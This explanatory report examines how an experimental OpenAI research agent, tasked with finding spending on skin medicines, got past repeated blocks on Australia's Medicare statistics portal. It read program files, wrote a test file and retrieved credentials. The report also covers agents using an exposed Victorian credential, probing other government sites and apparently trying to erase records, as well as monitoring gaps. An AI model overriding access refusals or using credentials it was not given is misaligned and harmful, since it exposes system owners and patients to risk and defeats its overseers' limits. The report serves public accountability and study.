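# What the OpenAI agent did inside Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026

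## The Medicare portal and the agent that visited it

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an AI agent that OpenAI was running for its own research gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website of Australian health statistics. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines, and it opened both public files and files that the site does not offer to the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September. Officials did not at that stage believe that the agent had reached any personal information, but they were still investigating, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). In an email to the government two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, according to Information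 Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 29 September, the company named three more bodies whose websites or systems its models' activity had involved. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists them as the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research.

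### Medicare and Services Australia

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It is separate from the American programme of the same name, which mainly serves people aged 65 and over. According to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), the scheme began in 1984 and pays all or part of the cost of seeing a general practitioner (GP) or specialist, and of surgery, pathology tests and scans. AIHW is a government statistics agency, and the agent sought its data before turning to the Medicare site.

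The scheme works through a price list, the Medicare Benefits Schedule, which gives each service an item number. Item 23, for example, is a standard GP consultation of less than 20 minutes. A doctor who "bulk bills" claims the benefit directly from the government and accepts it as full payment, so the patient pays nothing. Otherwise the patient usually pays the bill and claims the benefit back. A parallel list, the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, covers prescription medicines, and pharmacies lodge those claims.

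Services Australia processes these claims and pays the benefits. *Uptake of video telehealth in general practice*, a study of national claims data, counted almost 164 million GP services in 2022 alone, each of which left a record. Researchers, doctors and journalists have good reasons to want figures drawn from those records, though the public can reasonably want the records themselves kept off the internet.

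### What the portal offers

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service (the portal) supplies statistics about the programmes that Services Australia administers. Services Australia promises "instant access" to them on its website and names health professionals, researchers, journalists and the general public as the intended users. The statistics cover medical services, medicines (including a separate scheme for veterans), and the national immunisation and organ donation registers. The health department also directs people to the portal from its page *Medicare data, statistics and reporting* to build their own reports by period or location.

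Visitors can use Services Australia's *Medicare Item Reports* page without an account. They enter one or more item numbers, choose a few options from drop-down menus, and click "Create Report". The report can take up to two minutes to generate when the server is busy. It includes links to breakdowns by patient age range and gender. Visitors can also chart the results over time or download them into a spreadsheet.

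The portal openly reports public spending on medicines, the subject of the agent's task. Services Australia's *Monthly and Quarterly Standard Reports* page has tables of the benefits paid for prescriptions, in total and by category of patient. Other tables break down the same spending by state and by broad class of drug, based on the part of the body the drug mainly acts on. A person given the same task could have collected a good deal of material there without difficulty.

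Anyone who wants statistics beyond those in the tables can request them from Services Australia by email, sometimes for a fee. A site like this one also needs files that visitors are not meant to open, such as the programs that build the reports and the settings those programs use. In accounts of the incident, "non-public files" means files on the portal's server that the site did not offer to visitors. The term does not by itself imply that the files held anything about patients.

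### One consultation, counted and recorded

Much of the argument about the incident concerns the difference between aggregate statistics, which are totals over many people, and patient-level records, which each describe one person. Item 23 illustrates the difference well because doctors and patients claim it more than any other item.

Widagdo, Kemp‐Casey and colleagues (2025), in *Denominator Matters*, took the portal's figures for item 23 for the financial year 2021–22, which ran from July to June. The national total was 71,255,099 claims. The portal also publishes a rate, which it calculates by dividing the number of services by the number of people enrolled in Medicare and scaling the result to 100,000 people. For item 23 the rate was 271,246 per 100,000. Working backwards from the two figures, Widagdo and colleagues arrived at an enrolled population of 26,269,568:

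71,255,099 ÷ 26,269,568 × 100,000 ≈ 271,246

The average enrolled person therefore had about 2.7 standard GP consultations in the year. The portal breaks the total down by state or territory, age range and sex, but gives the public no finer detail. The smallest groups Widagdo and colleagues could examine were groups like women aged 85 and over in the Northern Territory.

State totals can show who gets less care without identifying individual patients. *Utilisation of subsidised genetic and genomic testing*, a study of a group of Medicare-funded tests, found that in 2023 the Northern Territory received little more than half the national average of services per person, and Western Australia received 69% of the average.

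A patient-level record of an item 23 consultation would describe a single visit. The telehealth study used such records under controlled access, and they included the date of service and coded numbers for the patient and the doctor. AIHW's *Medicare Benefits Schedule services data* lists the patient's postcode as another field that a claim can supply. The table compares the two. Its right-hand column describes the kind of entry and contains no real person's data.

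| | Portal report on item 23 | Patient-level record of an item 23 visit |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | 71,255,099 claims in 2021–22 | One claim |
| Time | Period in which Services Australia processed the claims | Date of the consultation |
| Place | State or territory of the patient's address | Patient's postcode |
| Patient | Age range and gender | A coded number, the same for each of that person's claims |
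| Doctor | Nothing | A coded number |

The coded patient number matters most because, although it contains no name, it links all of one person's claims into a medical history. Someone who knows roughly when an acquaintance had an operation and a couple of check-ups may find that only one history in the data fits.

In 2016 the federal health department published the complete Medicare and medicines billing data of a tenth of Australia's population, nearly 3 million people, for 1984 to 2014. The department believed it had removed anything that could identify them. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) showed that "a few mundane facts often suffice to isolate an individual", and that public information was enough to name some of the patients. According to a later paper by the same team, *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), the federal privacy regulator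 still held that the patients were not "reasonably identifiable" under the Privacy Act. The researchers had by then identified several of them with confidence, so the regulator's view is hard to accept as a description of the risk, even if it was a defensible reading of the Act. In the 2026 incident, therefore, the absence of names in a file would not show that the file was harmless.

Totals can also come close to describing individuals when the group is small. *Mental health and use of Medicare Benefits Schedule follow-up mental health services* (Usher, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) used the portal's reports on an item reserved for Indigenous patients and found 146 claims nationwide in 2019. Split across the four age groups, two genders and four quarters in the data, those claims average between four and five per cell. The portal does hide some small groups. For instance, it prints an asterisk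 in place of figures for people registered as non-binary until their number passes a threshold.

Even so, Usher and colleagues note that the public database does not include individual-level data. According to the government's catalogue entry for *Medicare Benefits Schedule Statistics*, anyone can get aggregate data online, but researchers can obtain records of single services only under terms that satisfy the law under which the government collected them. This fits with Albanese's description of the portal as a public-facing site of "non-sensitive" information. It is evidence of what the portal was built to show, but it does not establish what the agent opened.

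### The agent

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT takes in text and produces text. In an ordinary chat, it answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent is the same kind of model connected to software that turns its output into actions, such as requesting a web page or running code. The software returns the result to the model, which produces the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A person sets the goal but does not have to approve each step.

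OpenAI sells a similar product, ChatGPT agent. Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk* describes how it uses its own virtual computer to navigate websites, carry out multi-step research, and write and run code. The agent that reached the portal ran on an internal model, which OpenAI used in its own research, rather than a public one. Information Age describes it as lacking the typical safeguards of public models. These commonly include training to refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on which actions the software will carry out. A company may leave some of them off a model under development to see what the model can do, or because it has not yet added them.

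Accounts of what the model was doing that day differ slightly. Albanese said that OpenAI's research team was using it for internet-based research into public medicine spending. SBS News reported that the activity was part of internal training and evaluation, meaning the shaping and testing of a model's behaviour. Both accounts can be true if the question about medicines was a task set to train or test the agent. In either case, "internal" refers to who was using the model, and its requests still went over the open internet to a working government website.

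That website, like any other, can refuse a request by sending back an error message or a notice instead of the file. An ordinary visitor normally stops there, partly because a web browser presents links and forms, and most people have neither the skill nor the time to look for another way in. Most people also take a refusal to mean that they don't have permission. A researcher who is turned away from a file will conclude that she isn't allowed to have it, and will write to the agency or make do with the published tables.

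An agent that can write code and make many attempts quickly has much less practical difficulty getting around a block. The model receives a refusal of permission as more text. Depending on how its developers have trained and instructed it, the model may treat that text as a reason to stop and report back or as an obstacle to completing the task. According to Albanese, the agent met repeated blocks in June and found a way around them.

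### The public record

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from a handful of documents, and most of them originate with either OpenAI or the Australian government.

- OpenAI's email of 10 September 2026 to Services Australia is the earliest account that the company gave the government. ABC News later obtained it, and Information Age quotes several of its sentences.
- The transcript of Albanese's press conference in New York on 24 September is the first full official account. Albanese's office had learned of the incident only the weekend before.
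- OpenAI's blog post of 29 September contains the company's apology and names the other bodies involved.
- The terms of reference for the government's rapid review, which Albanese announced on 24 September, are on the website of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, under the title *Terms of Reference*.
- The review's 18 recommendations came out on 10 November.
- Almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages became public on 23 November, when Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled them in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

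*Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, cites the Guardian for the claim that the review's report and findings remain unpublished. Readers therefore have the government's proposals without the reasoning or facts behind them. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, helped with the forensic investigation, but none of the documents listed here is a forensic report or a full log of the agent's steps. Albanese also said anything touching on national security would stay confidential.

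The gap affects how far readers can rely on the statements. OpenAI's assurance about patient records rests on the company's review of its own agent. Albanese's assurance was explicitly provisional, and he gave it less than a week after the news reached his office.

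## From the research task to the non-public files

The published accounts agree that the agent looked for a statistic, had trouble finding it, got past the portal's controls, and then read and wrote files on the server. They differ on details, a few of which affect how serious the access was.

### The assignment

OpenAI had assigned the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI's blog post of apology, gives this exact topic, while Albanese gave only the general subject. Gibson (2026) reproduced much of the post in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, for the South African news site IT-Online.

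An answer would be the benefits the government paid for skin medicines in some part of Victoria, divided by that area's population. Calculating it requires totals but no information about individual patients.

The portal's public tables list skin medicines as a separate class, so a visitor could work out a figure for Victoria as a whole. But the tables would not contain the answer if "communities" meant towns or districts within Victoria, and OpenAI's wording allows either reading. The narrower reading would explain why the model, as OpenAI wrote, "had difficulty obtaining that information".

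According to the statement that Gibson reproduces, OpenAI draws tasks like this one from "a broad collection of research questions spanning many subjects" and uses them to train a model to find, interpret and analyse public information. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese had assumed there were commercial reasons for finding out how much was being spent on particular medicines and where spending was changing. OpenAI's explanation better fits such a narrow question and the use of an experimental model that the company did not intend to release.

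In training of this kind, a developer typically has a model attempt a question many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to act as it did in the high-scoring ones. In an evaluation, the developer only records the scores. An agent that reports being unable to find a figure may well score lower than one that produces it, and a model trained on such scores can learn to keep trying when it ought to stop. OpenAI's account of the run leaves out how it scored the task, so this is only a plausible explanation of the agent's persistence.

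The company also wrote that its models "are supposed to answer these questions using publicly published statistics". This shows what OpenAI expected, but not whether the agent's instructions contained the restriction.

### The failed attempt on AIHW's data

According to Information Age's timeline of the papers tabled in parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from AIHW before it moved on to the Medicare statistics portal. Albanese's outline on 24 September left out the AIHW attempt and went straight from the research task to the blocks.

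OpenAI's post covers AIHW in a separate entry, which Gibson reproduces, and there it refers to "agents" in the plural. The agents retrieved aggregate statistics, some from AIHW's website, and OpenAI believes the material they downloaded was already public. OpenAI also says that "separate attempts to bypass access controls were unsuccessful" and that the activity did not compromise AIHW's systems. The entry does not link the failed attempts to the question about skin medicines or to the model that reached the portal.

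Both versions can be true if the agent in Information Age's timeline was one of several that visited AIHW. But only the tabled papers, as Information Age summarises them, indicate that one agent failed at AIHW and then went directly to the portal. The papers are emails and text messages by people who learned of the run long afterwards, so their account probably comes from OpenAI's records.

AIHW holds many kinds of data, including unreleased totals, so "non-public medical data" does not necessarily mean patients' records. None of the accounts suggests that the agent was looking for such records, and it did not need them for its task.

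If the sequence is right, the access to the portal is harder to regard as an accident, because the agent had already tried to get around AIHW's access controls when it got around another agency's. An agent that got into a closed area once, without having met a barrier before, may have made something like a mistake. AIHW's restricted data stayed closed because its controls held, and nothing in the accounts indicates that the agent stopped of its own accord.

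### The blocks and the way around them

Australian Prime Minister Albanese is the main source for the blocks. He said the agent met "repeated blocks", which were "telling the AI agent, no", and "found a way around those blocks". He did not say which website had blocked the agent. It could have been AIHW's, the portal or both, and he may have combined two episodes into one.

OpenAI's phrase about "difficulty" is milder and does not mean the same thing, since a search can run into difficulty because the figure has not been published. A block may also result from a missing page or a software fault rather than a restriction on who may have the file. Nobody outside the investigation can tell how many of the blocks were refusals of permission without seeing the sequence of requests and responses.

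Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the turning point much as Albanese did. According to AsiaOne, he said the agent engaged in "misaligned behaviour" to gain unauthorised access after the site denied it information. OpenAI also uses "misaligned" to describe model behaviour that departs from what the model's developers or users intended.

After being blocked, the agent tried what Albanese called "alternative ways to obtain the info that it wanted". He said these "led to unauthorised access into some other areas", but did not describe the attempts or say how many there were. OpenAI was no more specific, saying the model "discovered a way to gain non-public access to the service". Katy Gallagher, the minister, said the agent had reached "infrastructure behind the public-facing" portal.

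Marles said the information "was not sitting behind a particularly high fence," but that the agent had "scaled the fence" all the same. In his account, the portal's protection was weak, but the agent still had to get past it. That rules out the most innocent explanation, that the agent merely downloaded files someone had left in the open by mistake.

In its post, OpenAI distinguishes the access from what it calls the "follow-on activity". After gaining access, the model reviewed technical information about the system and the source code of the programs that run the service. So the agent had at least two chances to stop and report back, first when its ordinary search failed and again when it found it could open files that the site did not offer.

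The company says the agent did all this "with the objective of trying to find the information it was originally looking for". That is believable, because the agent also retrieved statistics, but it is hard to check from outside. A list of opened files does not show whether the agent was searching for one number or exploring the server more widely. The best evidence would be the agent's own record of its steps, including any reasoning it wrote down.

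Officials and OpenAI agree that nobody told the agent to break in, though they word it differently. Marles said, "It wasn't asked to." In its post, OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that they had done so "in ways they were not directed to", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

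None of these three statements is a claim that OpenAI had told the agent to keep out of non-public files. An agent can do something nobody directed it to do without disobeying anyone, if its instructions left the matter open. By 10 November the government was nevertheless using the phrase "a rogue AI agent", which Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes from Albanese's media release. "Rogue" suggests that the agent departed from its instructions, but the public has not seen them.

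### 18 June or 19 June

Albanese dated the run to 18 June. According to Information Age, the tabled papers put the access at around 4 to 5am on Friday 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. Both dates are correct, because it was then about 2 to 3pm on 18 June in New York and about 11am to noon in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

Albanese used the American date for the run, although the transcript of his New York press conference is dated in Australian time. The same time difference is why OpenAI's apology is dated 28 September on the company's website, while Australian outlets reported it on 29 September.

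A third date, 18 July, is a mistake. AsiaOne's story attributes it to Albanese, but the transcript of his remarks has "June 18". The story seems to have come from a news agency, since NPR's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) has nearly the same headline and an Associated Press byline, so other outlets may have repeated the error. (Both headlines also attribute the website to the health department, although Services Australia runs it.) OpenAI also dates the activity to June, and says it found the activity while reviewing earlier runs after a separate July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

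The choice of month changes OpenAI's delay in telling anyone by 30 days. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days, the figure in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), while counting from 18 July gives 54. The 84-day figure combines a US start date with an Australian end date, because OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September in eastern Australia, when it was still 9 September in the United States. Using either country's dates throughout gives 83 days.

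"Around 4 to 5am" could mean that the agent was active on the portal for about an hour, or only that someone had estimated the time of the access to within an hour. None of the accounts gives a start and end time.

### What the agent did on the server

The table lists the agent's actions on the portal's server. The wording of OpenAI's 10 September email comes from Information Age, and the wording of the 28 September post comes from Gibson.

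| Action | Who states it |
|---|---|
| Opened public and non-public files | Albanese, 24 September |
| Read portions of internal program files and settings | OpenAI, email; the post refers to source code and technical system information |
| Obtained a list of files | OpenAI, email |
| Created a small test file and read it back | OpenAI, email; Albanese and the post refer to files in the plural |
| Retrieved aggregate statistics | OpenAI, post |
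| Ran commands | OpenAI, post |
| Retrieved credentials | OpenAI, post; the email had reported no evidence of this |

Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI. Albanese confirmed that the agent had opened non-public files and written to the server, but he did not describe the files.

OpenAI was also less forthcoming in public at first than it had been in private. Its statement on 24 September, the day the news broke, said the accessed information "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) quotes the statement from an earlier report by Cyber Daily. Two weeks before, OpenAI had disclosed in the email to Services Australia that the model had read parts of program files and settings and had created a file. The word "included" keeps the public statement from being false, but someone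 who read only that statement would have thought the access was much milder, limited to some totals and file names.

Services Australia had probably not yet released at least some of the statistics when the agent retrieved them. Marles said the information the agent had accessed was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public, according to AsiaOne. He was probably referring to the statistics, because an agency has no reason to publish its program files or settings.

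### One test file or several

It was briefly unclear whether the agent had written anything to the server. A successful write would show that the agent had some ability to change the server as well as read from it, and the server's operator would then have to establish what else might have changed.

On 24 September, Albanese said Services Australia had advised that the agent "engaged in writing files as well to the internal server", and that investigators were looking into it further. OpenAI's statement that day mentioned only statistics and file names, so Novaknown reported that the company's published account did not corroborate the claim. It called the claim the least independently supported part of the story.

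That was a fair description of what was public at the time. But two weeks earlier, in an email of 10 September, OpenAI had told Services Australia that the model had been able to "create and read back a small test file on the server". The email was not yet public when the first stories appeared. According to Bot Mutiny, ministers released it later in September. In its post of 28 September, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that the model "wrote files".

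Everyone now accepts that the agent wrote to the server, which OpenAI was the first to report. OpenAI referred to one file in its email, but both Albanese and OpenAI, in its later post, used the plural without giving a number. OpenAI's review was still under way when it sent the email, so it may have found more files afterwards. Services Australia, which Albanese named as his source, could also have found more on its own server. The plural may also be loose wording, which is plausible in Albanese's spoken remark and somewhat less so in OpenAI's prepared apology.

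OpenAI and Albanese also differ slightly on why the agent wrote to the portal. OpenAI's word "test" suggests that the agent created the file to find out whether it could, and reading the file back would have confirmed that it had worked. Albanese said that the agent wrote files "in order to do this", and "this" seems to refer to getting at the information in the portal, which would make writing files part of how the agent reached the data. Both descriptions could be true of the same file, since a test can be a step towards something else, but neither OpenAI nor the government has explained the connection.

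The sentences Information Age quotes from the email do not describe the test file's contents or what happened to it afterwards. The file's small size is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's description of it gives no information about any other files there may have been.

### Credentials, deletion and continuing access

OpenAI also told Services Australia in the same email that its review had found no evidence that the model had deleted data, established "ongoing access" (a way of getting back in later) or accessed credentials such as passwords and keys.

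In the post of 28 September, as Gibson reproduces it, OpenAI listed "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics" among the things that the model had retrieved from Services Australia. On an ordinary reading, this contradicts the assurance about credentials from 18 days earlier. The company may have looked more closely at the files that the model had read and found credentials in them, or it may have started to use the word more broadly. OpenAI does not mention the earlier assurance or explain the change in the part of the post that describes the run.

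The later statement deserves more weight because OpenAI had had more time to examine its records by then and had no obvious reason to make the incident sound worse than it was. Anyone relying only on press reports of the email would get the wrong impression on this point.

Neither statement indicates that the agent used any of the credentials it retrieved to go further, and Albanese said on 24 September that the available evidence showed no broader compromise of Services Australia's network. How much the retrieval matters depends on what the credentials would have given access to. OpenAI's summary omits this, and there may be good security reasons to do so.

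OpenAI has said that a review found no evidence of deletion or ongoing access. No one has contradicted this, but the reversal over credentials shows that such statements can change. OpenAI can search its own records of what the agent sent and received, while Services Australia can check the server for missing files or anything that should not be there. If the two sets of records matched, they would be much stronger evidence than either set alone. The forensic investigators, whom ASD assisted, could have compared them, but the investigation's results are not public.

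### Missing details

Four pieces of information would settle most of the remaining questions about the run, and the public has none of them.

The exact prompt matters most. OpenAI has paraphrased the research question, but an agent usually receives other instructions, such as which tools and sources it may use and what to do if it cannot find an answer. If the agent was clearly told to use only published statistics, it would have disobeyed its developers by opening non-public files. If it was told only to find the figure, much of the fault would lie with the people who wrote the instructions, even though they had not asked it to open those files either.

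OpenAI has not named the model, which its post describes as "experimental, internal-only". That description does not show how capable the model was or whether OpenAI later developed it into a product. Without the model's name, outside researchers cannot connect the incident with anything OpenAI has published about its models' behaviour.

The company has not released the agent's reasoning either. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they act, and developers can read these afterwards, although they don't always reflect why the model acted as it did. The agent's reasoning might show whether it interpreted the blocks as refusals of permission or as technical faults to work around, and what the test file was for. When Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", he assumed that it had registered the blocks as a "no", though he sensibly qualified the phrase with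 "if you like".

Finally, none of the accounts states whether anyone at OpenAI was watching the run or any software was monitoring it. The access happened late on a Thursday morning in San Francisco, so staff there could have noticed it, though the number of runs might have prevented that. According to Information Age, the review that later found the incident covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", far too many for people to follow one at a time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company has since announced "expanded monitoring" of its research, which implies that there was less monitoring in June but doesn't show how much less.

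The government may already have some of the answers. In its email, OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia's security teams and to provide "supporting evidence". Officials held a technical briefing with the company on 22 September. Gallagher said that until that briefing, the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing.

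## The three other government systems

OpenAI named the three other bodies in its apology of 28 September: AIHW, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (BOCSAR) and the Victorian Department of Health. At AIHW, the agents failed to get into anything restricted. At BOCSAR, a model got internal technical information from a public tool. In Victoria, agents queried a reporting system with a credential they may have had no right to use. These descriptions come from OpenAI's post, as Gibson reproduces it. None of the three agencies appears to have published its own account.

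### How officials and reporters described the access

Albanese said on 24 September that a forensic investigation would establish "what other government systems were affected", according to the Prime Minister of Australia transcript. He did not name them or say how many there were in his opening statement. An AAP report that day, published by The Queenslander as *'Unacceptable': OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026), said three systems "may have been impacted" and listed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) and departments in New South Wales and Victoria. Hollingworth (2026), in Cyber Daily's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, described the three as "potentially compromised".

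| Date | Source | Wording | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Albanese | "affected" | Other government systems, unnamed |
| 24 September | The Queenslander | "may have been impacted" | AIHW and departments in two states |
| 24 September | Hollingworth | "potentially compromised" | Three other government systems |
| 28 September | OpenAI | "accessed", in ways "not authorised" | Australian government websites |
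| 10 November | Government media release | "infiltrated" | "government websites", including the portal |

A website can be "affected" merely by receiving some extra traffic. Anyone who opens a public page has "accessed" or "reached" it, and Bot Mutiny used "reached" for all four systems. "Compromised" is much stronger. In computer security, it usually means that an intruder has defeated a system's protections, so its owner can no longer be sure the data are private or the software unaltered.

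Officials also used the stronger word inconsistently. Marles said on 24 September that the Medicare system "has not been in any way compromised", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Albanese had said hours earlier the agent wrote files to that system's server. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Marles meant only that the agent had done no lasting damage.

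### AIHW

AIHW compiles national statistics on subjects such as hospitals, diseases and welfare services. Besides trying and failing to access its restricted data, OpenAI's agents collected totals that were apparently already public, partly through outside browsing and download services. They also queried the data behind AIHW's charts.

OpenAI's entry for AIHW includes the sentence "There was no system compromise", but its entries for BOCSAR and Victoria include no similar statement. The evidence indicates that the agents accessed public material at AIHW and tried but failed to enter a closed area. "Potentially compromised" was a reasonably cautious description on the first day, but nothing published since supports it.

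The timing of the attempts is less clear. According to Information Age, the papers tabled in parliament place a failed attempt on AIHW just before the agent accessed the Medicare portal. But Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, found evidence of an attempt more than a day after that access. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates this attempt to 20–21 June in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), whereas the agent accessed the portal on the evening of 18 June UTC.

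Time zones can't explain a gap that long. The most likely explanation is that agents tried AIHW at least twice, once before the portal and once after it. This would fit OpenAI's wording, since it wrote both "agents" and "attempts" in the plural. A different agent with a different question may have made the later attempt.

### The New South Wales crime statistics bureau

BOCSAR publishes statistics on crime and the courts in New South Wales. It is part of the state's justice department, which is probably why AAP referred to a department. BOCSAR's Crime Mapping Tool lets the public see how much crime police have recorded in each area.

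An OpenAI model used the tool to research public crime statistics, a separate task from the question about skin medicines. It sent requests through the public tool, which gives visitors' browsers the credentials those requests need. It received the application's configuration, information about operational jobs, logs, and data describing the website. According to OpenAI, the model did not access individuals' crime records.

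Someone looking up burglary rates would have no use for most of this, and BOCSAR probably didn't mean to offer it. But OpenAI's entry does not mention any block or refusal that the model had to get around. The model asked for the information and BOCSAR's system provided it, so Marles's comparison to an intruder climbing a fence doesn't fit this episode well.

"Accessed" is the right word here, but it is harder to settle whether the access was unauthorised. In its general apology, which covers all the websites, OpenAI concedes that its models used them in ways they "were not authorised to", but the specific entry describes a public tool answering requests. BOCSAR could resolve this by saying which of the information it regarded as closed.

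### The Victorian health department

The Victorian system belongs to the Victorian Agency for Health Information (VAHI), which reports on the state's health services. OpenAI's agents found an exposed credential and used it to query VAHI's reporting system. They retrieved aggregate survey statistics and information about how the reports were set up. OpenAI says the agents did not access individual medical records or survey responses that could identify anyone.

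The company left open whether this was a breach, writing that how much of the information should have been accessible "is unclear, and depends on VAHI's access policies". That is fair, because some websites deliberately give every visitor a credential, as BOCSAR's tool does. If VAHI's system worked the same way, the agents did roughly what an ordinary browser does.

If instead someone had left the credential in view by mistake, using it was entry without permission, however easy it was. A mistake is more likely because OpenAI called this credential "exposed", whereas it said the tool "supplies" BOCSAR's credentials. The evidence supports "accessed" and, more tentatively, "accessed without authorisation". Of the original three, Victoria's is the most likely case of unauthorised entry, but only the department can confirm it.

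### Whether one agent visited all four

OpenAI says the agent approached four websites separately, at least one of them for an unrelated task. AAP's phrase "impacted by the breach" could suggest that the agent broke into the Medicare portal and moved from there into other governments' systems, but OpenAI's account does not support that.

OpenAI refers to "an OpenAI model" at the portal and at BOCSAR, but to "agents" at AIHW and in Victoria. It does not say whether the same model was behind all the activity. In Bot Mutiny's paraphrase, the Guardian was still writing in November that "the agent" had accessed Services Australia data and three other systems. The singular is misleading because OpenAI found similar behaviour at the three other systems during the same month, and they had no known technical connection with the Medicare portal.

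### Later notifications

The list of four bodies was soon out of date. On 29 September, the day Australians read the apology, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June and obtained historical, non-public data on bushfires. OpenAI told the state government and ASD after a 48-hour review, and made the case public on 2 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, counts this as the sixth Australian government website that OpenAI had notified since September.

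The website apparently belonged to the state's national parks and wildlife service, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) names in connection with a disclosure that week. With the four bodies in the apology, that makes five. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have publicly named the remaining one or described what happened there.

A notification does not by itself show that an agent broke in. OpenAI said it would "err on the side of notification" when its models' activity exposed a possible weakness, even if it was unclear whether the owner had meant the information to be public. The unnamed case could therefore be as mild as AIHW's or as serious as the portal's. The bushfire case is a clearer instance of unauthorised access than the unnamed case or any of the three systems in the original announcement, because the data were reportedly non-public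 and the access was reportedly unauthorised. However, the data were old and perhaps unimportant.

### From September to November

The forensic results are unpublished, so nearly everything the public learned about the three systems after 24 September came from OpenAI. The government has not said whether it checked the company's descriptions against the agencies' own logs or, if it did, whether the descriptions were accurate.

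The government's language became stronger. In September, Albanese said an agent had "infiltrated an Australian Government website". The media release of 10 November, which Bot Mutiny quotes, says that a rogue agent "had infiltrated government websites", including the Medicare portal, but does not identify the others. "Infiltrated" may be fair for the parks service and possibly for Victoria, but it is wrong for AIHW on the evidence made public so far.

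The papers tabled on 23 November suggested a milder conclusion about AIHW, since they matched the statement in OpenAI's apology that the attempt there had failed. The match is only modest corroboration if both accounts come from OpenAI's records, as seems likely.

### Outside researchers' findings on other websites

Transluce published its findings on 23 September, the local date when Albanese spoke in New York. It had examined records from urlquery.net, a security service that scans web pages, and identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents. It concluded that agents had been using the service to get around restrictions and reach more of the public internet.

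Cable and colleagues also found three attempts to hack providers of public data. One targeted AIHW. The other two targeted the University of New Mexico, on 25–26 May, and Data USA, a website of American public statistics, on 28 May. These two came about three weeks before the Medicare run, and their only link to it is a similar pattern of behaviour. The researchers traced agent activity back to at least 6 March, with possible earlier signs in November 2025.

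Transluce left the attribution partly open, linking "at least some" of the activity to groups of agents that earlier investigations had attributed to OpenAI. Two headlines named OpenAI without that qualification. The trade publication SecurityWeek ran *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026), and Fortune ran *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). The Fortune article highlighted signs that the agents might still have been active in September, including a possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange. The attribution matters because, if those agents were OpenAI's, the behaviour continued after the company's security team had documented the Medicare incident in August.

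A week later, the lab reported further cases in North America. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two rudimentary hacking attempts that failed, one on a US Department of Education database and one on Library and Archives Canada. Agents had also used aggressive tactics "short of hacking" on websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. The researchers found no case in these records where an agent obtained information that was not already public.

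The Education Department case took place on 17 June, the day before the Medicare run. Agents made more than 200,000 requests while looking for school statistics, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026). The data they wanted appeared to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well models research a topic online. The match suggests what sort of task the agents had, but it doesn't identify who ran them, because any developer can use a published benchmark. Transluce said it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", though the tactics were consistent with activity others had attributed to the company.

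A second investigation, by the digital forensics start-up Asymmetric Security, did attribute the activity it found to OpenAI. Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the start-up's researchers counted 55 websites targeted between March and 20 September, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was public. The researchers said the activity "extended beyond searching for information", and they found signs that the agents had tried to erase records.

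Asymmetric had begun work only days before. Smalley said it was prompted by reports that OpenAI's agents had "hacked" the Australian government and the US Department of Education. Transluce reported that the attempt on the department had failed and that its link to OpenAI was uncertain, but within about a day of publication it was being described as a successful hack by OpenAI.

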